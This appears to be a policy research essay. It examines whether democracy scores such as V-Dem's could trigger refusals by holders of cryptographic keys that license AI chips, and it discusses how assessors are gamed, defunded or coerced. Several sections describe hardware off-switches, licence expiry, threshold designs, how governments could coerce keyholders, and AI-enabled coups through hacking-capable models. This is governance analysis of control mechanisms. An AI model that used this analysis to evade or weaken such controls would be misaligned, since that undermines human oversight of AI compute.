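In early 2025 the Trump administration froze US foreign aid and then cancelled much of it. Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) counts more than 1,600 cancelled grants for democracy, human rights and related work, worth over $14 billion and including all US electoral assistance. NPR's *Trump funding freeze halts decades of U.S. democracy work around the world* reports that the National Democratic Institute put two-thirds of its Washington staff on unpaid leave, and that its sister organisation did the same. Bush and colleagues count the institute among the high-quality election monitors. Low-quality monitors do not depend on American money, so the cuts weakened only the more credible ones.

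Freedom House lost money too. LayoffTracker's *Freedom House Inc layoffs in 2025*, a tally of official notices, lists 106 workers affected that April and May. According to Freedom House, the Charles F. Kettering Foundation later pledged $500,000 over two years to Freedom House's annual ratings because their funding was at risk. The US State Department also removed key sections from its human rights reports in 2025, which Freedom House said would leave policymakers and companies with less information.

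The freeze was probably not retaliation for low US scores, since it covered almost all foreign aid and began before Freedom House had published its US rating for 2025. But a government that funds an assessor can severely weaken it without meaning to influence any score. V-Dem was less exposed to the freeze because much of its money comes from Swedish public institutions.

### Which measures are hardest to game

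Indicators based on written law are the easiest to verify, since anyone can look up whether a statute exists, but they are also the easiest to game. A government with a majority can pass the required law in a week and then ignore it, or add an exception that a checklist does not cover.

Official statistics record what happens in practice, but the government usually collects them and may be able to improve them without falsifying anything. Hungary, for example, promised to reduce single-bid tenders. A ministry that has made such a promise could have a friendly company submit a second, losing bid, which would improve the statistic while the same firm still won. Election results are harder to manipulate in this way, which is part of their appeal to Little and Meng, but a government can still make the contest unfair long before anyone votes.

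Anonymous expert panels are probably the hardest assessors to game directly. Officials do not know whom to bribe or threaten, and specialists who have seen courts ignore one statute will not give much credit for a new one. But anonymity also makes any shared bias hard to check, and it lets a government tell its citizens that unnamed enemies wrote the assessment. It does not protect the organisation that runs the panel, because a government can still put pressure on its named directors and donors.

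The expert score seems the best starting point for a trigger with serious consequences, provided someone checks it against facts that are hard to fake. An opposition election victory soon after a low score would be a good reason to review the score.

### When a cosmetic reform takes hold

A reform that a government adopts purely for show can still have real effects. Many governments first invited election observers in the 1980s and 1990s to look committed to democracy, which other countries rewarded. Bush and colleagues cite research linking high-quality observers to better elections and more changes of government. Incumbents also won fewer votes at the polling stations that observers visited.

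Hungary's Integrity Authority may turn out to be another example. When Magyar's government wanted a serious anti-corruption body, it could strengthen one that already had staff and a legal basis.

By contrast, the Wilson Quarterly describes a study of 944 elections between 1990 and 2007 that linked high-quality monitoring to later declines in the rule of law. Governments may have stopped stuffing ballot boxes and put pressure on judges and journalists instead, as Armenia's experience suggests. Both sets of findings could be true, since elections can become cleaner while courts lose independence. A cosmetic reform is probably more likely to take hold if it gives an independent person some power, such as an observer's access to the count, than if it only changes the wording of a law.

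### Defences and what they cost

If a supplier uses several assessors, a government has to fool or discredit more than one of them. The supplier must name them in advance, or the government will sponsor its own. International IDEA asks how outsiders can know which observers are reliable when they disagree. Assessors can also be less independent of each other than they look. The EIU's economist told the Indian diplomats that its index relied heavily on outside sources, including Freedom House. If both organisations lower a country's score, they may partly be repeating one judgment. Cuts at Freedom House could also eventually affect the EIU's ratings.

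Keeping the weights secret makes it harder for governments to target the items that most affect their scores. Suppose an assessor has 20 questions and will count ten. A government that knows which ten can make cosmetic changes on five of them and improve half its result. If the assessor picks the ten at random after the year has ended, five cosmetic changes will affect 2.5 of them on average, or a quarter of the result. A government that reforms in all 20 areas loses nothing on average from the random selection.

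The drawback is that a country's score may change when conditions there have not. Chile's rank in the World Bank's *Doing Business* fell under President Michelle Bachelet, rose under her conservative successor and fell again when she returned. The Center for Global Development attributes almost all of this to changes in the Bank's method, and Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, publicly apologised to Chile. Drawing the questions in public would reduce suspicions of bias but not the random changes in scores. Secret weights also weaken the incentive to reform, because a finance minister cannot promise the cabinet that a particular change will raise the score enough.

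Assessing what a government does instead of what its laws say would catch most reforms that exist only on paper, but it takes time, as it did with case allocation at Hungary's supreme court. It also requires more judgment, which gives the government more to dispute.

After the Bank's failures, Machen and colleagues recommended some simpler precautions: written procedures, routine outside audits, publication of the underlying data and a ban on sharing ranks outside the team before the report was final. If that ban had been in place in October 2017, Kim's aides would not have known that China's rank was about to fall. But the ban would also take away a government's chance to correct honest mistakes, which the EU's budget regulation guarantees. An assessor could reduce this conflict by showing a government the facts behind its score but not the score itself.

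Separate funding is the hardest of these defences to arrange. The Bank could have stopped selling advice to countries it ranked, but it would have lost the income. Kettering's pledge to Freedom House is $250,000 a year, a modest sum for a report that covers nearly every country. A supplier that relies on a score could pay for it several years in advance, so that nobody could withdraw the money after an unwelcome result. But the assessor would then depend on the organisation that uses its findings, and a hostile government would have another donor to attack.

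## Could an outside assessment make AI compute keyholders refuse?

An outside assessment could not make keyholders refuse at present, because the kind of keyholder this would require does not exist. Researchers have designed chips that would stop working unless several parties kept approving their use, but nobody has built even a prototype of a shared approval system. No published proposal seems to tie that approval to a democracy score. Companies do cut off governments and officials from computing services, but usually because another government has blacklisted them.

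### Proposals for shared control

Most later designs develop two ideas that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024. One is a shared "start switch", which would hold back a large computing job until every party had signed. The other is a licence on the chip itself. A small processor would hold a digital certificate that a regulator renewed periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if the certificate expired.

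An expiring licence is more reliable than an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block such an order. But the owner cannot renew a licence without the keyholder's signature. Expiry also makes refusing easier, because the keyholder only has to do nothing. To override a refusal, a government has to force the keyholder to sign, which is harder than silencing an objection.

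*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers how attackers might abuse such licences. Anyone who stole the keys that create them could run the chips without limit, so several independent parties would have to cooperate to use the keys. Destroying every key would disable the chips for good, so the keyholders would keep backups in different places. Each licence would last for days, leaving time to restore a broken connection before the chips stopped. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), each chip instead gets a budget of calculations, and a national regulator or treaty body decides whether to grant more.

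*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes giving the keys to major states, which would all have to sign any change to the rules the chips enforce. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, but a majority could extend the existing set, so that no single state could force concessions from the others by refusing to sign. A more drastic version would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI compute. States that had fallen behind could then press the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

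Under some designs, a chip would run with a licence from any one of several governments, so it would stop only if all of them refused. For refusal to work as a trigger, the chip would have to require something closer to unanimous approval, even though unanimity gives each keyholder a veto.

In these designs, keyholders would refuse because a training run looked dangerous, a developer had broken a safety rule or some chips had gone missing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme for advanced AI, but an autocracy could join too. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a forum post, proposes an international organisation to control computing resources. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls for a loose network of democracies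 to build and govern AI together.

The nearest thing to a score is the pilot index in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, which rates how vulnerable countries' democracies are to AI-driven decline. One of the index's five pathways to decline is economic, through lost jobs and rising inequality. A well-governed country could be highly vulnerable in that sense, so a poor score would be a weak reason to refuse a government anything.

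### What works today and what exists only on paper

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. Five are relevant to a refusal by keyholders.

| Mechanism | State of development | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company suspends a customer | In wide use | Does not reach chips that the customer owns |
| Export controls on chips | In use | Smuggling through third countries |
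| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Nearly ready | Customers can split their work among providers |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Approval of large runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to choose the parties |

The mechanisms in use today leave the decision to one company or one government. A V-Dem trigger would need the mechanisms in the last two rows of the table. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. If the firms began now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and late 2034. Until then, chips already in data centres would run without a licence.

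Security is another obstacle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a flaw in the chips' protective features could force owners to replace millions of expensive chips. There is also no settled rule for what happens when a keyholder fails to answer. If silence counts as refusal, an illness or a broken link could halt a legitimate job, but if it counts as consent, a government can get approval just by stopping the keyholder from replying.

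### Who already cuts off computing services

Governments write most of the lists that decide who can buy AI chips or use computing services. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and several other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls by sorting countries into three tiers, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares to first class, coach and no ticket. Countries in the first tier could buy chips almost freely, while those in the second faced caps. Companies in the second tier could buy more if they cut their supply-chain ties with China and met strict security standards. Access was therefore conditional, but the condition concerned China rather than democracy. The Trump administration later withdrew the scheme.

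Sanctions can target individual officials. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the American decision had still disconnected Khan, and no outside assessor had taken part in it.

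OpenAI and Anthropic also publish their own lists of countries where customers may use their models, and both lists have left out China and Russia. The companies choose the countries themselves, within the limits of sanctions and export law. A company may also restrict one model to selected customers. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post, describes how Anthropic gave a group of firms including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase early access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so they could repair their own systems first.

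Microsoft's response to a newspaper report comes closer to an external trigger. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its other work for Israel continued. But Microsoft was an American company refusing a foreign customer, and it acted on evidence of a particular misuse of its own product, which a democracy score does not provide.

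### A supplier that refused its own government

The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic is the best available test of what happens when a supplier refuses its own government. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

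Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01pm on 27 February 2026 to drop its restrictions. The Next Web (2026) reports that the deadline passed without agreement and that President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the military.

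The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on two separate legal grounds, so the company challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. The judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

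Anthropic's refusal hurt the company considerably but had little effect on the government, because the Pentagon still had access to AI. According to an opinion article in the Miami Herald, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and the US military was still using Claude to choose bombing targets in Iran a week after the formal ban.

A keyholder arrangement would solve the problem of substitution, because a rival could not supply someone else's signature, but the government could still retaliate. Anthropic at least had large revenues from other customers and the money for two lawsuits. A keyholder at a small institute or university might have neither, and the government could punish the keyholder under laws unrelated to computing.

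### The argument for a V-Dem trigger

The case for tying keyholders' approval to V-Dem's score depends on five premises:

1. A government free of domestic checks could use large-scale AI to make itself very hard to remove.
2. V-Dem can assess that government without coming under anyone's influence.
3. The score falls in time for a refusal to matter.
4. Keyholders are able to refuse.
5. Refusing does more good than harm.

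It is reasonable to worry that AI could help people seize or keep power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues share Forethought's concern that AI could free autocrats from their dependence on workers and soldiers, and they expect it to make surveillance cheaper. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* adds that a model good at hacking lets a smaller group disrupt important infrastructure, so fewer people need to agree to a coup. This danger comes from running a finished model, so a trigger that covers only new training runs would miss much of it.

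But a fall in V-Dem's index does not show how a government uses AI. A president who sidelines the legislature may use AI only to process tax returns, and a government with an excellent score may be building a surveillance system that no expert has heard of yet. The premise therefore supports greater caution towards a government whose score has collapsed, but it does not show that any particular computing job is dangerous.

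V-Dem appears independent on present evidence. Swedish public money pays for much of its work, its experts are anonymous, and India's campaign against its downgrade did not change the result. Yet governments put heavy pressure on the World Bank over a ranking that mainly affected their reputation with investors, and access to compute would be worth far more. A rival power could also push for a lower US score, since it would gain if the score fell far enough to restrict the Pentagon's access to compute. Its intelligence service might try to identify and pay some of V-Dem's experts, or hack the organisation before publication.

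Honest experts might change their ratings too. An expert who rates judicial independence for a research dataset can give a low mark without worrying about the consequences. If the same mark could interrupt a country's military computing, some experts would rate more leniently and others more harshly. V-Dem would also have to agree to the role, and it has good scholarly reasons to decline.

V-Dem publishes its score three to fourteen months after an event, which can be soon enough to respond to a slow capture of institutions but not to a coup. A rule that covers both needs a faster signal in addition to the index.

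The fourth premise is more doubtful. Even if the hardware existed, it could not identify the customer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that a chip cannot verify who ultimately benefits from a computation. An interior ministry could hire a contractor whose job would look like any other company's. Keyholders would have to rely on customer records from cloud companies, which profit from large government contracts. A government that already has a copy of a powerful model could also run it on older chips without a licence.

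Whether refusal does more good than harm depends partly on its aim. If the aim is to persuade a leader to restore the courts, the Hungarian case is discouraging, because Orbán's government let about €2 billion in EU funds lapse instead. The leader's willingness to reform matters less if the aim is to keep a dangerous tool from a government for as long as that government is dangerous. The EU's suspension protected part of its budget in this way, even though it didn't change Orbán's mind. Denial is the better argument for a compute trigger, but it works only if refusal is nearly complete, and the section on the fourth premise gives reasons to doubt that it would be.

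The harm would be substantial. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre full of recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and that is no longer a large facility by leading developers' standards. A government may also share a data centre with hospitals, researchers and firms, and with its own opponents, including state authorities, newspapers and campaign groups that need AI of their own.

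Another problem is that the rule would mainly bind declining democracies that had agreed to it, which could leave them weaker than autocracies that had not. China's score is already near the bottom of V-Dem's scale, so a trigger based on a fall would never apply to it. A trigger based on a fixed level would apply, but China would presumably never install foreign-controlled switches in its own data centres. Supporters can rightly answer that citizens need protection from their own government whatever China does, but this will not persuade many defence ministries.

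### Keyholders who live under the government they refuse

The EU and MCC each withhold their own money from somebody else's government. Hungary could veto EU decisions, but it could not send police to the Commission's offices in Brussels. A country that loses an MCC grant has no power over MCC's Board. But a compute keyholder may be based in the country whose government it refuses, and that government can then fine it, prosecute it, replace its managers or change the law that gave it a key.

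The United States is the hard case because so much of the hardware is there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of the world's advanced AI computing clusters at almost three-quarters in May 2025, compared with 14 percent in China and less than 5 percent in the European Union. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies should build more data centres, partly because a government can regulate, tax and inspect one on its own soil far more easily than one abroad. But a government that had escaped its domestic checks would have the same advantages.

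Foreign suppliers have some influence. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that produce advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. If their governments cut off the United States, American data centres would eventually fall behind. But existing chips would keep working for years, and the United States could immediately retaliate against two allies that depend on its military protection.

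Putting some of the keys abroad protects against government coercion only if the foreign keyholders can block a job on their own. Suppose there are nine keyholders, six in the United States and three in other countries, and the US government can force all six domestic ones to sign. If a job needs six approvals or fewer, the government can always run it. If a job needs seven or more, the foreign keyholders can stop it, including when the government is behaving well.

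The same difficulty appears with any other numbers. Let h be the number of domestic keyholders and k the number of approvals that a job needs. A refusal can survive a government that controls every domestic key only if h is less than k. But then the domestic keyholders cannot approve a job by themselves, so the foreign keyholders acting together can veto every job. Drafters who want protection against a government that controls every domestic key therefore have to accept this foreign veto.

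The drafters can escape the dilemma only if the government does not control all the domestic keyholders they choose. If there are h domestic keyholders and the government can force at most c of them to sign, the number of required approvals, k, must be larger than c but no larger than h. With six domestic keyholders, four of them controlled by the government, a requirement of five or six approvals works. The government's four keys are then too few to approve a job, but the six domestic keyholders can approve one together even if the three foreign keyholders refuse.

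The protection depends mostly on keyholders inside the country, such as a minority party in the legislature, state governors and perhaps a scientific academy. This is somewhat awkward, because the trigger is meant to work after domestic institutions have failed. But autocratic legalism takes time, and a government that has captured its courts may not yet have captured every state governor. Foreign keyholders help reach the number of refusals needed when some domestic keyholders have given in.

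### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. If a country's democracy score fell, approval would become harder for a while and a review would start. The rule covers large AI jobs that the national government runs or commissions, including work for the military, the police and the intelligence services.

The president, the majority party in the legislature, the minority party, the state governors, the national academy of sciences and the large cloud companies each choose one of the nine keyholders. The parliaments of three allied countries choose the other three. A separate panel of five retired foreign judges carries out reviews and decides whether a coup has taken place. The national legislature confirms these judges in advance.

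| Situation | Approvals needed | Refusals that block a job |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 of 9 | 5 |
| The score has fallen | 6 of 9 | 4 |
| The panel finds a coup | 8 of 9 | 2 |

The requirement rises to six when the Liberal Democracy Index falls by more than 0.10 in one year or more than 0.20 in five, with both scores taken from the same V-Dem release. At least one other assessor, named in advance, must also have lowered the country's score. The panel then has 90 days to hear the government's reply and publish its reasons. It may return the requirement to five if it concludes that the fall was an error. Otherwise the higher requirement lasts until the index is again within 0.10 of its earlier level.

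The panel may find that a coup has occurred if someone removes the elected leader by force, closes the legislature or cancels a national election. It has three days to decide. If it finds a coup, the requirement of eight lasts until an elected government is in office.

Civilian uses continue at every stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes one way to allow this, through "baseline rulesets", short lists of work that chip owners keep the right to run after a licence expires. Small clusters may run anything, and larger ones may run specific jobs that authorities have already signed as safe, such as a medical model with its safeguards in place. However, nobody can reliably change the baseline afterwards, so if a model on the list turned out to be dangerous, a government that the keyholders had refused could keep using it.

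### The rule applied to the United States and to a coup

V-Dem's 2025 scores, published in March 2026, showed a drop of 0.18 for the US. Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit had also recorded falls, so the illustrative rule would have raised the requirement from five approvals to six that month, without automatically stopping any job.

The panel would have had to publish its view by June. The administration could have argued that V-Dem's experts were hostile academics and that the other two assessors had recorded only small changes. After checking V-Dem's anonymous ratings, the panel would probably have left the requirement at six, because all three assessors had recorded a decline. The requirement would have returned to five once the index reached 0.65.

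The practical effect would have depended on the job. Suppose the president could count on three approvals, from the president's own keyholder, the majority party's and that of the cloud companies, which would not want to lose federal contracts. The other three would have to come from the minority party, the governors, the academy or the allies. A project to forecast hurricanes would get them easily. A system for identifying people at protests might not, but with six approvals required, stopping it would still take four refusals, so the three foreign keyholders would need at least one American to join them.

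The higher requirement is a mild consequence for the largest one-year fall in V-Dem's US series. It would also have come too late to apply to the most important dispute so far over the US government's use of AI, because Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic passed in February, before V-Dem had published the scores.

If the necessary chips were in use, officers seized power in a country on 10 January and the panel found a coup on 13 January, the number of keyholders required would rise to eight. Even if the officers held all six domestic keyholders at gunpoint, they would still need two of the three foreign ones. Chips that last renewed their seven-day licence on 9 January would fall back to the permitted civilian work on 16 January. V-Dem's score for the year would appear about fourteen months after the coup.

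Six days is still a long time, since soldiers usually win or lose a coup within a few days. Shorter licences would help, but with one-day licences, a failure in the licensing system could halt legitimate government work by the next day. The rule would do more to stop the new rulers from using AI to consolidate power than to stop them from seizing power in the first place. They could still use older chips, or run a model they already had on clusters small enough for the baseline to allow.

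Fully automatic refusal would look very different. The table assumes that keyholders must refuse every large government job once the index is below 0.60.

| Question | Illustrative rule | Automatic refusal below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens in the United States in March 2026? | One more approval, and a review | All large government jobs stop as their licences expire |
| What if the score is wrong? | The panel can correct it within 90 days | The refusal lasts at least until the next annual score |
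| What happens after a January coup? | Eight approvals within days | Nothing for about fourteen months |
| What can a government gain by threatening keyholders? | Perhaps enough approvals | Very little, if they have no choice |

The last row describes an advantage. A keyholder who has no discretion can tell an angry minister that there is nothing to discuss, so the minister has less reason to apply pressure. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because a chip cannot verify a published score without someone sending it to the licensing system with a valid signature. Whoever signs the score would hold the only key that mattered, and the government could identify and threaten them.

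Automatic refusal also bases its heaviest consequence on an uncertain estimate. The US score was 0.57, with roughly a 30 percent chance that the true value was above 0.60. Halting the Pentagon's large AI jobs on those odds would have been reckless, particularly while American forces were fighting in Iran. The graduated rule is much better, though it still needs hardware that nobody has made.

### The democratic objection

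Americans elect their president and Congress, but not the five professors at Swedish, Norwegian and American universities who head V-Dem, and they cannot learn the names of its experts. If a V-Dem score restricted what the US government could do with computers on American soil, people whom voters cannot remove would be helping to govern the country. Hungary could dispute the Commission's evidence and go to court, but there is no right to appeal a V-Dem score. Some changes that lower a score may also be changes that a president openly promised and voters chose.

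Ansari expects many states to refuse to let outsiders disable their chips, and considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering. The objection would matter even if V-Dem's assessments were always right, because it is about who may decide to disable the chips.

The best reply is that a democracy can bind itself in advance. Constitutions already stop elected majorities from doing certain things, and Hungary accepted the rule of law as a condition of joining the EU. A legislature could adopt a compute rule while its democracy was healthy, choose the assessor itself and confirm the judges. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a technical version, in which owners commit their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot back out early. Under the illustrative rule, V-Dem's score would only add one approval and start a hearing, and the foreign keyholders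 would need American support to block a job, except after a coup.

The weak point in this reply is that a ruling party that can pass a law can also repeal it, and would want to do so just when the rule began to matter. Making the rule irrevocable for ten years would bind voters who had never agreed to it. A sensible compromise would let any legislature repeal the rule but delay the repeal until after the next national election. Voters would then have the final say, provided the election was fair.

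The reply fails if chip companies or foreign governments impose such a rule without the affected country's consent, and the objectors are then right, whatever V-Dem's merits. Outsiders could still play a more modest role as observers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a form of licensing in which an outside party can see the licences but cannot veto them. Such an observer could report that a government whose score had collapsed was running unusually large AI jobs, and leave the response to the country's own legislators, judges and voters.
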